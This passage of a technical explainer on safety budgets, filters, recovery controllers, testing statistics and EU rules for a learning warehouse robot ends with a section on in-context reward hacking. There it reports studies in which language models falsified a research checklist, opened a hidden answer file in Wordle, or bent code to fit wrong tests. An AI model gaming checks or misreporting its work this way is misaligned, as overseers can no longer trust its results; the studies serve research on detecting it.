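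SCARED also has a multiplier, but it changes only during training. A-Lag's multiplier starts at zero in each deployment and changes after every episode, while the network's weights stay fixed. $B_{\max}$, the largest budget in the training range, is a fixed scale, and $\eta$ is the step size.

With a budget of 4, a scale of 10 and a step size of 10, an episode with a cost of 9 raises the multiplier from 0 to $10 \times (9-4)/10 = 5$. If the next episode has a cost of 3, the multiplier falls by 1, to 4. Suppose two actions are equally likely without the penalty, and the cost head assigns a cost of 0 to one and 0.5 to the other. The probability of the higher-cost action falls from 50% to about 8% after the first episode, then rises to about 12% after the second.

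Kwon's group proves that for any fixed context, a higher multiplier never raises the expected predicted cost of the next action. As the multiplier increases, this expected cost falls at a rate equal to the variance of the predicted costs, so the penalty has no effect when all actions have the same predicted cost. The proof does not cover the real cost of an episode, because different actions lead to different situations.

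The table compares A-Lag with safe AD trained on the written teacher's recordings, which is the same kind of student without A-Lag. The middle column shows A-Lag's network with the multiplier held at zero. Return is the average over the last three episodes.

| Task | Cost, safe AD | Cost, multiplier at zero | Cost, A-Lag | Return, safe AD | Return, A-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 3.85 | 3.64 | 3.45 | 0.894 | 0.832 |
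| Point | 10.04 | 10.20 | 9.69 | 0.173 | 0.164 |
| Car | 14.77 | 14.28 | 11.80 | 0.489 | 0.461 |
| HalfCheetah | 3.70 | 3.89 | 3.59 | 206.7 | 218.5 |
| Ant | 5.55 | 3.54 | 4.08 | 350.9 | 286.4 |

A-Lag had a lower mean cost than safe AD in all five tasks and a lower return in four. The evidence that the multiplier itself lowers cost is weaker. The differences in cost for Point and HalfCheetah are small enough to be due to chance. In Ant, A-Lag's network already had a lower cost than safe AD with the multiplier at zero, probably because of variation between training runs, and turning the multiplier on raised the cost. With other mixtures of strong and weak teachers, A-Lag had the lower cost in 16 of 25 comparisons.

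The multiplier changes only after the robot has exceeded its safety budget. In the example, the episode with a cost of 9 ends before the penalty changes, and the first episode in every new aisle has no penalty. The cost head also predicts cost only one step ahead. If the warehouse robot pulls a box halfway off a shelf, the immediate cost is zero, even though the box will probably fall a second later. Q-Barrier's critics are at least trained to predict that later cost.

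The upper limit $\lambda_{\max}$ is also a compromise. Kwon's group set it to the largest tested value that kept return above 75% of its unpenalised level on training tasks. Once the multiplier reaches this limit, further overspending no longer raises it. An owner who cares more about preventing damage than about making deliveries would set the limit higher, though in the navigation tasks a larger multiplier did not reliably prevent overspending.

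### Rationing the budget step by step

LILAC+, which Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, presents for conditions that change over time, turns the budget into a limit on each action. In its simplest form, the limit divides the remaining budget equally among the $N_t$ steps left:

$$\tau_t = \frac{b_t}{N_t} .$$

If an action's predicted cost is above $\tau_t$, the system replaces it with an admissible one or with a fallback. As long as the predictions are correct and an admissible action always exists, the robot cannot exceed its budget, because no step uses more than its share of what is left.

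The rule suits costs that build up gradually, such as heat or wear, but gives odd results for collisions. At the start of a run, the warehouse robot's limit would be $2/3{,}000$, or about 0.0007 per decision. A reach with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a contact has an expected cost of 0.001, so the system would forbid it. If the robot avoided all contact until ten decisions remained, the limit would rise to 0.2 per decision, which would allow a 20% chance of hitting a rack. The rule would therefore restrict the robot most when it has the most to learn, and allow the most risk near the end of the run, when new information is almost worthless.

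Tomashevskiy also lets $N_t$ be an estimate of future exposure to danger. If the engineers counted reaches instead of decisions, a robot with ten reaches ahead could accept an expected cost of 0.2 on the next one. They would still need a cap, because an unused budget raises the limit towards the end.

The full method also lowers the limit when it predicts that risk will rise or that conditions will change faster than the system has recently been able to handle. For example, a warehouse robot might lower its limit as a floor becomes wet, if it can detect the water.

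In a simulation of a car merging into motorway traffic, Tomashevskiy found that LILAC+ led to fewer safety violations than fixed constraints or no constraints, while earning a competitive reward. But LILAC+ identified current conditions partly by reading them from the simulator, which a real robot cannot do. It may also update its policy's weights while it runs, so the test does not show how rationing works with a policy that learns in context while its weights stay fixed. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that one driving task does not establish safety elsewhere.

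### Rehearsing before the run

*Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* (Han, Kim and Lee, 2026) describes SAS (Self-Alignment for Safety), a method that takes effect before the robot moves. A transformer trained on recorded data contains both a policy and a model of how the world responds to actions. It generates several imagined episodes from the robot's starting position. The program selects a safe segment and places it in the context as an example to follow. The policy then behaves more like that example, without any change to its weights.

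The selection relies on a Lyapunov condition, an idea from control theory. A Lyapunov function assigns each situation a number that never rises along an acceptable path, as the energy of a ball rolling in a bowl never rises, so a path that starts below a given level stays below it. In SAS, the number depends on how often the learned model expects the policy to take an action in a given state, $\hat\rho(s,a)$. Its energy term is

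$$E(s,a) = -\log \hat\rho(s,a),$$

which is high for rare combinations. The method prefers paths whose rarest moment is still fairly common. If the rarest steps of two imagined routes have estimated frequencies of 0.02 and 0.001, it favours the route with 0.02.

Han and colleagues report that SAS reduced costs and failures by up to a factor of two in simulated navigation and movement tasks, without lowering return. SAS treats familiarity as a sign of safety, which is reasonable if the recorded data mostly shows careful behaviour. This is less reliable for the low crossbar in the new aisle, because if nothing like it appears in the data, the imagined reach will pass through empty space and may look safe. SAS also does not check each action, so a robot that drifts away from the rehearsed path needs something else to stop it.

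### Handing control to a recovery policy

Filters choose a better action for the next moment, but a robot that is already losing its balance may need a whole sequence of movements, so a recovery controller like SLowRL's takes over for as long as that sequence lasts. In SafeExplorer, the simulated training method by Daneshmand and colleagues, the trigger is a distance $D(s)$ from a safe posture, such as standing upright:

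$$\text{the main policy acts if } D(s) \le d, \text{ and the recovery policy acts if } D(s) > d .$$

Designers choose the limit $d$ so that the recovery policy takes over well before a fall. It therefore takes over often, usually when the robot would not have fallen. During training, the limit grows and the main policy controls the robot over a wider range of postures. The recovery policy's weights stay fixed throughout, and Daneshmand and colleagues assume that it remains available after release.

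Takeover is only as reliable as the recovery policy. In simulation, the policy's interventions ended in a fall more than 40 times as often on Ant as on HalfCheetah. For the warehouse robot, suitable triggers might be wheel slip or a box sliding in the gripper. The recovery policy could then slow the base, lower the arm and set the box down, but it cannot help once a jar has hit the floor.

Takeovers also affect learning. SafeExplorer updates the main policy's weights, and Daneshmand's group shows that the update goes wrong if it treats the recovery policy's actions as the main policy's own. The method therefore excludes those actions from the part of the update that makes chosen actions more or less likely, but still counts the rewards that followed.

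An in-context policy could run into a similar problem, because its next action depends on a record of earlier ones. If the record contains the action the policy proposed rather than the one the robot carried out, it will pair the outcome with the wrong action. The record should contain the executed action and a flag marking the takeover, and training should include episodes with takeovers. Q-Barrier's tests did this only in part. In the grid, the filter was active while the policy collected training data, but in the other four tasks it could not change any actions until after training.

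### Speed, force and stop functions

Q-Barrier's policy and critics share an encoder. If the encoder fails to represent a person's hand beside a box, the policy may reach for the box and the critics may predict a low cost. Adding more critics would not help, because they would all use the same faulty encoding. Functions that protect people therefore need separate sensors and a separate way to stop the motors, in addition to the low failure rate that the industrial standard requires.

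A separation monitor shows how simple such a function can be. Suppose the robot drives at 1.5 metres per second, takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared. It travels 0.3 metres before braking and 0.75 metres while braking, and stops after 1.2 seconds. In that time, a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.92 metres. The monitor must therefore trigger a stop when the person is about 3 metres away, plus an allowance for sensor error. If the robot drives at 0.5 metres per second, the distance falls to about 1 metre. The function needs a distance, a speed and tested brakes, and it works the same way whatever the policy has learned.

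A force function stops the arm when the measured load on the joints reaches a limit. It has to react fast enough that the force stays within what a person can bear while the arm comes to a stop, so a force limit is of little use without a speed limit. An emergency stop has to work even if the computer running the policy has crashed.

Stopping can be dangerous. If the gripper opens when it loses power, an emergency stop drops the box. If the arm has trapped someone against a rack, locking its brakes keeps the person trapped. The gripper should therefore hold its load without power, and someone nearby must be able to push the arm away by hand. Both are hardware requirements, and training cannot make up for hardware that fails to meet them.

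### A layered design for the warehouse robot

The methods deal with different failures, so the robot needs several of them. It also needs a counter, which requires no learning, to add up the logged costs and halt the robot once a run has used up its budget. With a budget of 2, a cost of 1 per contact and 5 per dropped item, the worst logged total is 6, from one contact followed by a dropped item. This assumes that costs come one at a time and that halting causes no further damage. The counter prevents the run with 20 contacts that an expected-cost constraint would allow.

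| Layer | When it acts | Hazards it handles | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained with a budget | At every decision | Avoidable scrapes and drops | It sometimes chooses a costly action |
| Budget filter | Before each action | Reaches and grips with a predicted cost above the remaining budget | The critics underestimate the cost, or no proposal is safe |
| Cost counter | After each logged cost | Repeated contacts and drops | The sensors miss the damage |
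| Recovery controller | When the wheels slip or the load shifts | Skids, tipping and falling boxes | The recovery fails |
| Independent force, speed and separation functions | At all times | The arm or base striking or trapping a person | A sensor or brake fails |
| Aisle gate with its own stop circuit | Whenever someone opens it | A stack falling on a person | Someone is already inside when the run starts |

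The budget covers only the scrapes and drops, and the gate enforces the rule that nobody is in the aisle. The gate should stay locked until the robot has stopped and the stacks have settled, because stopping the robot when the gate opens does not steady a stack that is already leaning. Someone also has to check that the aisle is empty before each start.

Q-Barrier is the better starting point for the filter if the maker can train Q-Barrier's critics in a simulator, because it can act before the first event that uses any of the safety budget. A-Lag would suit a policy distilled from a teacher, but the operator should set a lower budget for the policy's first run, since the multiplier is still zero then. Kwon and colleagues have not tested the two together. Both penalise predicted use of the budget, so a robot that used both might become too cautious to complete its fetching tasks.

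When commands from different layers conflict, the layer that protects people has to take priority. The recovery controller may override the policy and the filter, but its commands must pass through the speed and force functions, because a quick swing of the arm that saves a box could strike someone. Engineers therefore have to design recovery movements that work within those limits. For example, if the safety function stops the robot when its arm reaches 1 metre per second, a recovery that needs the arm to move at 2 metres per second will not work.

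## Testing the robot before release

The maker has to test the safety layers together with the policy, because a filter or recovery controller changes which actions the robot carries out, and the outcomes of those actions enter its context. A policy that behaved well on its own may therefore learn something different once the layers are active. The maker also needs to measure how often and how far the robot exceeds its safety budget, because the average use of the budget per run hides this.

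### How often and how far

Kwon and colleagues point out in their A-Lag study that earlier work on safe ICRL judged safety by the mean cost of an episode. This measure can mislead when users choose different budgets. Suppose one operator gives the warehouse robot a budget of 1 per run, another gives it 9, and every run has a cost of 3. The mean cost of 3 is below the mean budget of 5, but every run for the first operator goes over budget.

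Two other measures catch this. The violation rate is the share of episodes whose cost exceeds the budget. The excess cost is the mean amount by which episodes exceed it, counting episodes within the budget as zero. They are related by

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(G_c-\delta,\,0)\big] = P(G_c>\delta)\;\mathbb{E}\big[G_c-\delta \mid G_c>\delta\big],$$

where the last factor is the average overrun, the size of a typical violation. The table compares A-Lag with safe AD trained on the same teacher's recordings. Dividing the excess cost by the violation rate gives the overrun.

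| Task | Violation rate, safe AD | Violation rate, A-Lag | Excess cost, safe AD | Excess cost, A-Lag | Average overrun, safe AD | Average overrun, A-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.229 | 0.180 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Point | 0.139 | 0.137 | 4.20 | 3.88 | 30 | 28 |
| Car | 0.207 | 0.164 | 5.84 | 3.99 | 28 | 24 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.123 | 0.158 | 2.46 | 1.99 | 20 | 13 |
| Ant | 0.356 | 0.184 | 2.17 | 2.23 | 6 | 12 |

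With Ant, A-Lag went over budget about half as often as safe AD, but its violations were twice as large, so the excess cost was about 2.2 for both. Part of this difference comes from the multiplier. When Kwon's group held the multiplier at zero in the same network, the violation rate was 0.210 and the excess cost was 1.56, so turning it on made violations slightly rarer but much larger. An owner whose racks can withstand many light collisions but not a hard one would be better off without the multiplier.

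On HalfCheetah, A-Lag had a slightly lower mean cost than safe AD but went over budget more often. The multiplier did not cause the extra violations, because the violation rate was even higher, at 0.182, with the multiplier at zero.

The navigation results look worse in this table than in a list of mean costs. Navigation budgets ranged from 10 to 50, so when a robot went over, it overspent by nearly as much as an average budget. For a warehouse with a budget of 2, the equivalent would be a run with a total cost near 4.

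Test reports should also give the return alongside safety figures, because a warehouse robot could avoid violations by staying parked. In the grid, Kwon and colleagues tested CDT, a network that receives a target return and a cost budget but was not designed to learn across episodes. It had the lowest violation rate of the three methods, 0.108, but almost never found the goal.

The maker should count some events, such as serious contacts, separately, whatever their cost, because the total cost alone would not reveal them. Before testing starts, the maker should define a serious contact, for example as one hard enough to bend a rack or shift a stack.

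### Separate figures for the first runs

The robot knows least about an aisle in its first run, and an average over the whole deployment can hide a high violation rate in first runs. If half of all first runs go over budget but only 5% of the next eleven runs do, the violation rate over all twelve is below 9%.

In their Q-Barrier study, Kwon and colleagues require only that the average cost over a deployment stay within the budget, and they report that average for tests at different budgets. The filter met this requirement at most budgets and failed only when the budget was near zero. Because the test uses an average, a robot can pass it even though the filter raised costs in the first navigation episodes.

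In the A-Lag study, violation rate and excess cost both fell after the first episode in all five tasks. But Safe AD's violation rate with Ant dropped in the second episode and then rose over the rest of the deployment. The maker should therefore report each of the first few runs separately and the later runs in groups, at every budget the operator can choose.

An ordinary test yields few first runs because each deployment has only one. Testers can collect more by clearing the context and moving the robot to a different aisle after each run. At five minutes each, 300 first runs take 25 hours of robot time, plus the time to rearrange the racks.

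### How many runs are enough

If the robot completes $n$ independent runs without a serious contact, the highest rate $p$ that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 300 runs without a serious contact, $p$ is about 1%. At twelve runs an hour, that limit is 0.12 serious contacts an hour, or roughly one per eight-hour shift. Few warehouse owners would accept that rate, but 300 clean runs can't rule it out. A single serious contact in the 300 runs would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

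The formula assumes that the runs are independent, but runs that share a context are not. If the robot learns in its first run that a fast reach past a pillar saves time, it may repeat that reach in later runs. Suppose the 300 runs came from 15 deployments of 20 runs each. In the worst case, the runs within each deployment are either all safe or all unsafe, so the test amounts to 15 observations. The formula then shows only that at most about 18% of deployments contain a serious contact.

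The truth usually lies somewhere between these extremes. A standard approximation for the effective number of runs is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the number of runs per deployment and $\rho$ is the correlation between runs in the same deployment. With 20 runs per deployment and a correlation of only 0.1, 300 runs are worth about 103, and the limit rises from 1% to 2.9%. Nobody knows $\rho$ before the test, so it is safer to plan by the number of deployments. Showing that fewer than 1% of deployments contain a serious contact takes 299 deployments without one. At 20 runs each, that is 5,980 runs and about 500 hours.

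Deployments in the same aisle are not fully independent either, because they share the crossbar and the slippery floor. In the A-Lag study, Kwon and colleagues ran 15 deployments on every test task but resampled whole tasks to estimate the uncertainty of their results. Similarly, 15 deployments in one aisle give good evidence about that aisle but little about other aisles.

Comparing two policies can take even more data. In Ant, where the two violation rates were 0.184 and 0.356, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require roughly 100 independent episodes per policy. In HalfCheetah, where the rates were 0.123 and 0.158, it would require about 1,500 episodes per policy. A simulator can easily run that many episodes. The A-Lag study ran 4,500 HalfCheetah episodes for each trained network, but the same number of episodes would take the warehouse robot 375 hours.

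The maker also has to test the exact network it will release, because a good average over several networks doesn't guarantee that this one is safe. Kwon's group trained each method three times from different random starting points. In the Point task, A-Lag's mean cost was 0.12 lower than safe AD's in one pair of networks, 1.79 lower in another and 0.87 higher in the third.

### Comparison with rated safety functions

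Engineers rate the safety functions of machines on a much stricter scale. ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related parts of control systems, defines five performance levels by the probability of a dangerous failure per hour. The right-hand columns show how long a test would have to run without a failure to demonstrate each level with 95% confidence.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour, below | Failure-free hours needed | One machine running nonstop |
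|---|---|---|---|
| a | $10^{-4}$ | 30,000 | 3.4 years |
| b | $10^{-5}$ | 300,000 | 34 years |
| c | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 1 million | 114 years |
| d | $10^{-6}$ | 3 million | 342 years |
| e | $10^{-7}$ | 30 million | 3,420 years |

The industrial robot standard's limit of $4.43 \times 10^{-7}$ falls within level d. Engineers calculate such figures from the known failure rates of components, the use of duplicate channels and the share of faults that built-in checks detect. A fleet of 1,000 robots could log 3 million hours in about four months of nonstop work, but the maker would have to leave the software unchanged throughout. The robots would also already be working among people while the maker gathered the evidence.

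The limit of 0.12 serious contacts an hour from the 300-run test is 1,200 times the limit for performance level a, the weakest. But a performance level describes how rarely a safety function fails, while the test of the policy gives an idea of how often the robot will need that function.

### When the test conditions match the training too closely

This arithmetic applies only to conditions like those of the test. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) measured how much safety a policy can lose when conditions change. Its policies recommended insulin doses and meals for simulated patients with diabetes. The researchers trained eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms, each on one patient per group, and tested the policies on nine others whose bodies responded differently to insulin and food. The policies could not observe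 these differences directly.

The main measure was time in range, the share of time that blood glucose stays between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre. For seven of the eight algorithms, it was 8 to 13 percentage points lower on the new patients than on the training patients. For PPO-Lagrangian, the algorithm whose histories the original safe AD imitated, it fell from 85.3% to 75.2%. All seven had met the researchers' targets of more than 80% time in range and a risk index below 5 on the training patients, but they missed both targets on the new ones. The eighth, PCPO, did not get worse, but it had kept glucose in range only 37% of the time on the training patients.

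The size of this drop can't be used to predict the size of the drop in robots. Training on one patient is harsher than training on dozens of layouts. The tests also ran for seven simulated days while training episodes lasted one, which may account for some of the loss. These policies did not learn in context, and a policy that does might recover as it gains experience with a patient. But it would still have to treat that patient on the first day, and the results suggest that passing a test under training conditions is weak evidence of how it would perform that day.

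Kwon and colleagues then added a filter that predicts glucose two hours ahead and makes actions less likely if the prediction looks dangerous. For type 2 patients with an insulin pump, adding the filter to PPO-Lagrangian raised time in range by about 14 percentage points. For type 2 patients without a pump, it raised time in range by 4.5 points but also made glucose swing more widely, which a tester who recorded only time in range would have missed.

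The filter's safety margin is worth copying. Low blood glucose begins at 70, but the filter penalises any action predicted to take glucose below 80, which leaves 10 for prediction errors. If predictions are more than 10 too high in at most 5% of cases, an action that passes the check has at least a 95% chance of keeping glucose above 70. Q-Barrier did the reverse in its tests, enlarging the remaining budget by 25% or 50%. In either design, the safety argument depends on the size of the prediction errors under new conditions, so the warehouse robot's maker should measure them in unfamiliar aisles. For each action, testers can compare the cost the critics predicted for the rest of the run with the actual cost.

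### From the simulator to a supervised trial

Testing starts in simulation, which can run thousands of deployments without anyone getting hurt. The tests should include tasks like those in training, to check that the policy learned what it was supposed to, and then shifted tasks, which differ from those in training. The published benchmarks move goals and obstacles from the centre to the edge. Tests for a warehouse need a wider range of shifts, such as lower crossbars, heavier boxes, smoother floors, and combinations of these that training never included. If the maker changes the policy after seeing the results, the shifted tasks have in effect become part of its training, and the next test needs new ones.

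The next tests vary the context while the aisle stays the same. Huang and colleagues recommend comparing a robot's behaviour with an informative context, with none, and with a context that calls for a different but feasible behaviour. For the warehouse robot, the matched context would be a record of earlier runs in the same aisle. The mismatched one would come from an aisle where reaching from the left was safe, whereas the test aisle has a pillar on that side. If the robot does no better with the matched context than with an empty one, it isn't learning from its record. The mismatched context tests how many contacts the robot makes before it stops reaching from the left. In practice, the robot will have a mismatched context whenever an operator forgets to clear the old one.

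Testers have to reset the racks and the memory separately. If a box stays half out of its shelf after the first attempt, the second attempt is easier whether or not the robot has learned anything. Repeated attempts also inflate the results. A frozen policy that succeeds 40% of the time will succeed at least once in three attempts 78% of the time. Huang and colleagues therefore define the gain from memory at attempt $n$ as

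$$\Delta_n = S_n^{\text{keep}} - S_n^{\text{reset}},$$

where $S_n$ is the success rate at that attempt alone, with the memory of earlier attempts either kept or cleared. Both groups start from the same physical arrangement and have made the same number of attempts before. Testers can apply the same subtraction to contacts. Suppose that by the fifth run, the robot with its memory fetches eight boxes and touches the racks twice, while the robot without it fetches five and touches them once. The memory has then made the robot faster and rougher, which a comparison of success rates would present as pure improvement.

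Engineers can also start runs from situations that have already gone wrong. The survey describes RoboRecover, a benchmark that creates 2,000 such situations in simulation by replaying the beginning of a recorded action sequence and then handing control to the policy. A warehouse version might start with a box hanging halfway off its shelf. Testers could run this test once with the record of how the box got there and once without, to see whether the record helps the robot recover or leads it to repeat the mistake.

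Testing before release should also cover sensor faults. Huang and colleagues warn testers not to confuse a missing measurement with a measured zero. If the force sensor's cable comes loose and the software records zeros, every contact is entered in the context as harmless, and the robot may learn to lean on the racks. Testers can check for this by disconnecting the sensor during a run and confirming that the robot stops.

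Hardware tests without people begin with the stop functions, because every later test relies on them. After that, the robot can work with empty boxes and then with full ones. Testers rebuild some of the simulated aisles with real racks and compare the number of contacts. If the robot averaged one contact per run in simulation but averages three on real hardware, the simulated violation rates are too low, and the maker has to find out why before relying on the other simulated rates. These tests should last as many runs as the operator's longest permitted deployment, since Q-Barrier's costs in the Point task rose steeply once the robot went beyond its training length.

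In the supervised trial, the robot works at a real site with its normal loads, and a trained operator can stop it at any moment. The site's own rules still apply, including the empty aisle. The main difficulty is that a good operator steps in just before a contact, so the log shows none and the robot looks safer than it is. The maker should count each such intervention as a failure and record what the operator expected to go wrong. Huang and colleagues similarly separate problems the robot solved by itself from those that needed a human correction or a reset. It also helps to write down in advance which events will end the trial, because the first serious contact is easy to explain away after three good weeks.

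### Results in simulation and results on hardware

There is little published evidence for the later stages of this sequence. SCARED, safe AD, Q-Barrier and A-Lag all have budgets and measured costs, but the studies that introduced or compared them tested them only in simulation. The simulated robots also had a perfect cost signal, because the simulator registered every collision and every moment above the speed limit.

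Studies on real robots have the opposite gap. VLRLA's fruit-sorting arm learned in context on real hardware, but Shi and colleagues reported success rates and set no safety budget. The survey's comparison of memory methods also reports success without a safety budget. Zeva, a system that remembers the effects of its actions, raised success by 10 to 20 percentage points across five real tasks. TraceFlow, which corrects a robot's actions using records of earlier attempts, raised correctly ordered attempts in a real packing task from 21 to 39 out of 50. Neither result shows whether the robots handled things more gently or more roughly as they improved.

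TraceFlow also shows that tests in simulation and on hardware can give different results about whether a method works. Its overall score did not change in simulation, a more pessimistic result than the one on hardware. With safety budgets, simulation could easily be too optimistic instead, because real sensors miss contacts that a simulator would count, and the policy would then overestimate its remaining budget.

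Some hardware studies come closer, but none of them combined learning in context, a safety budget and measured costs on one real robot. SOOPER kept a real race car within a cost limit throughout training, but the car learned by updating its weights, not in context. Balaji's group measured the damage done by a real robot arm, but the arm neither learned in context nor had a safety budget.

Researchers could run such an experiment with a single arm and no warehouse. The arm would move boxes among padded obstacles that it cannot see, while a force sensor measures the costs and a camera counts the contacts that the sensor misses. The researchers would test several budgets, clear the context between layouts, and report the violation rate and excess cost for every run, starting with the first. They would also run a frozen policy in the same layouts for comparison. Until someone publishes such results,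 the decision to release a robot has to rest mainly on the maker's own hardware tests, and the simulated figures are better for choosing between methods than for predicting damage.

### EU rules on behaviour that changes after sale

Product law traditionally assumes that a machine behaves after sale as it did in the tests. The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, also covers machines whose behaviour changes after sale. It refers to "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and does not mention network weights, so a robot whose actions change as its context grows plausibly fits that description, even though its weights stay fixed. If it does, the maker's risk assessment must cover hazards that the maker can foresee from the intended evolution of the robot's behaviour, and the robot must not act outside its defined task and movement space.

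The rules are stricter if a component with such behaviour uses machine learning to perform a safety function, because an independent body must then take part in the assessment. This would probably apply to a budget filter if the maker relied on it to protect people, but not if it only protected boxes and racks. There is therefore a legal reason, as well as the statistical one, to keep learned components out of the force, speed and separation functions.

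Under both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, a change after sale can require a new assessment if it is a "substantial modification". In the Machinery Regulation, this term covers only changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that create a hazard or increase a risk. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, when a high-risk system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation for the first assessment are not substantial modifications. The Act's timetable has changed since 2024, so the maker has to check which duties apply on the release date.

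On this reading, a growing context changes the robot's behaviour but is not a substantial modification, provided that the maker planned for it and tested it. The documentation should therefore state the limits within which the robot may adapt: the range of budgets, the kinds of aisle, the maximum number of runs before the operator clears the context, and the layers that must stay active. If the operator retrains the weights on site or reuses the context in a different kind of building, the maker's test results no longer cover the robot, and the change may need its own assessment.

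## Finding hazards that the cost signal misses

A maker can test only for hazards that someone foresaw, and a new site will probably contain others. An unmodelled hazard is one that produces no cost signal, or a signal that is too small. A frozen policy may occasionally cause harm through such a hazard, but a policy that learns in context can learn to repeat the harm, because a harmful shortcut that earns reward and no cost enters the context as a success.

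Suppose the warehouse aisle ends in a glass panel. The robot's software counts a contact only when the wrist sensor measures more than 20 newtons, because swinging a heavy box also produces smaller forces. In its second run, the robot cuts the corner and its box brushes the glass with a force of 12 newtons. The software logs a cost of zero, and the robot saves enough time to fetch an extra box. It then takes that route more and more often. Suppose a frozen policy cuts this corner on 5% of trips, while the learning robot comes to do so on 90%. At eight boxes a run, the frozen policy would brush the glass about 5 times an hour and the learning robot about 86 times. Although one brush does no visible damage, a few thousand could loosen the panel.

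The safety budget can make this worse. Suppose the other route passes close to a rack, the critics predict a cost of 1.5 for the rest of the run on that route, and the robot has 1 left in its budget. Q-Barrier's formula would multiply the weight of the rack route by $e^{-0.5}$, or about 0.61, and leave the glass route at full weight. The filter would therefore steer the robot towards the glass route, where the software doesn't count the harm.

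### Six ways to miss a hazard

| Miss | Example in the warehouse | Why the log shows no cost |
|---|---|---|
| No sensor | The gripper squeezes a carton and cracks the jars inside | Nothing measures the contents |
| No cost term | The robot leaves boxes in front of a fire exit | The camera sees the exit, but nobody assigned a cost to blocking it |
| Threshold too high | A box brushes the glass panel | The software ignores forces below 20 newtons |
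| Delayed harm | A badly placed box falls two hours later | The run is over |
| Harm outside the sensed area | A box pushed too far back knocks another into the next aisle | The sensors cover only the robot's own aisle |
| Wear on the robot | The tyres lose their grip | Each metre of driving removes too little rubber to notice |

The glass panel belongs in two rows because the force is below the threshold and the damage comes later. Simulated costs can also miss this kind of damage. For instance, the damage formula of Balaji and colleagues assigns zero damage to any load below an object's threshold, however often the load recurs.

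Delayed harm is hard to handle even when someone notices it. If a box falls two hours after the robot's mistake and the operator enters a cost then, the context pairs that cost with whatever the robot is doing when the box falls. The robot may then learn to avoid a harmless action.

### Wear and the Open Ant

Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Ant*, describe a case in which learning damaged the robot itself. They built a real four-legged robot modelled on the simulated Ant that researchers use in many tests, including SCARED's. It weighs 1.2 kg, has 3D-printed legs and learned to walk in about an hour of practice on the real hardware, by updating its weights. Its reward was simply its progress in the required direction:

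$$r_t = (\mathbf{p}_t - \mathbf{p}_{t-1})^{\top}\mathbf{u}_t ,$$

where $\mathbf{p}_t$ is the robot's position and $\mathbf{u}_t$ the direction. The usual reward for the simulated Ant also contains a penalty for large actions and an optional one for strong contact forces. Lupu's group used neither.

While the robot learned, its feet gradually developed holes. Its steps also ground fine dust off the fibreboard floor, which changed the friction under its feet. These changes could affect the reward only if they made the robot walk more slowly. A penalty on strong contact forces might also have missed the holes, because repeated impacts caused them rather than one hard blow. The team fitted the feet with flexible plastic socks.

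A leg also broke during one of the learning experiments, possibly because a screw was missing. A cheaper version of the robot repeatedly reported overheating in its knee motors. In a stress test with the joints stalled under a heavy load, one of these motors shut down at 72°C after about half an hour.

Heat is the easiest of these problems to turn into a cost, because the motors already measure it and the Open Ant's software can include the readings in the policy's input. Detecting worn feet requires an inspection.

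Wear also makes a robot's context out of date. Once its tyres are worn, a record of successful turns on new tyres no longer matches how the robot handles, and clearing the record doesn't repair the tyres. Zhou and colleagues similarly point out that restoring an earlier policy cannot reverse a mechanical fault or a change in friction.

Worn tyres can also undermine the functions that protect people. If the warehouse robot's braking weakens from 1.5 to 1.25 metres per second squared, its braking distance from 1.5 metres per second grows from 0.75 to 0.9 metres. The separation monitor would then have to trigger a stop when a person is 3.4 metres away instead of 3. A short brake test on the same strip of floor before each deployment would reveal the change.

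### Learning to satisfy the signal

The route past the glass satisfies the cost signal but not the purpose behind it. Researchers call this reward hacking, or in-context reward hacking if the weights stay fixed and the behaviour develops from feedback in the context. The main experiments on the in-context form use language models rather than robot policies.

*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) tested four OpenAI models on tasks in which only cheating could earn a high reward. In one, the model had to edit a checklist so that unfinished research looked complete. After each failed attempt, the model received its reward, wrote down how it could do better and tried again with the whole record in its context. GPT-4o-mini never made the edit in 10,000 separate attempts, but it did so in 2% of the series of attempts with feedback. Rates for the other models reached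 97%. These figures are weak evidence of how often models cheat when honest work can also earn a high reward, but they show that feedback can lead a model to behaviour that almost never appears in single attempts. This is another reason not to test the warehouse robot only with an empty context.

Some newer models still do this. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026), models played ten games of Wordle, a word-guessing game, with full memory of the earlier games. A hidden file contained the answer, and the test software recorded whenever a model opened it. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often played several games before first opening the file, and after that they almost always opened it again. Qwen 3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 never opened it.

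In a wider test, twelve models played 21 kinds of game in series of three. The share of series with at least one hack, averaged over four types of hack, ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. In separate tests with five models, an explicit ban reduced hacking but did not eliminate it, and harder games mostly led to more hacking. All these models are older than GPT-6 Astra, the model in Zeng's robot experiments.

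A model can also go wrong without exploiting a loophole. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found no exploits by Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with a rate of 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 did badly when *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave it wrong feedback. The study asked six models to write programs and improve them over several turns, using tests in which two expected answers had been swapped. All six models did worse over the turns. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept getting worse, although it had kept improving with correct tests. GPT-5 often changed its program to fit a wrong test, then changed it back when it received correct feedback. In most of the models, the most common error was to reinterpret the task so that the wrong answers made sense.

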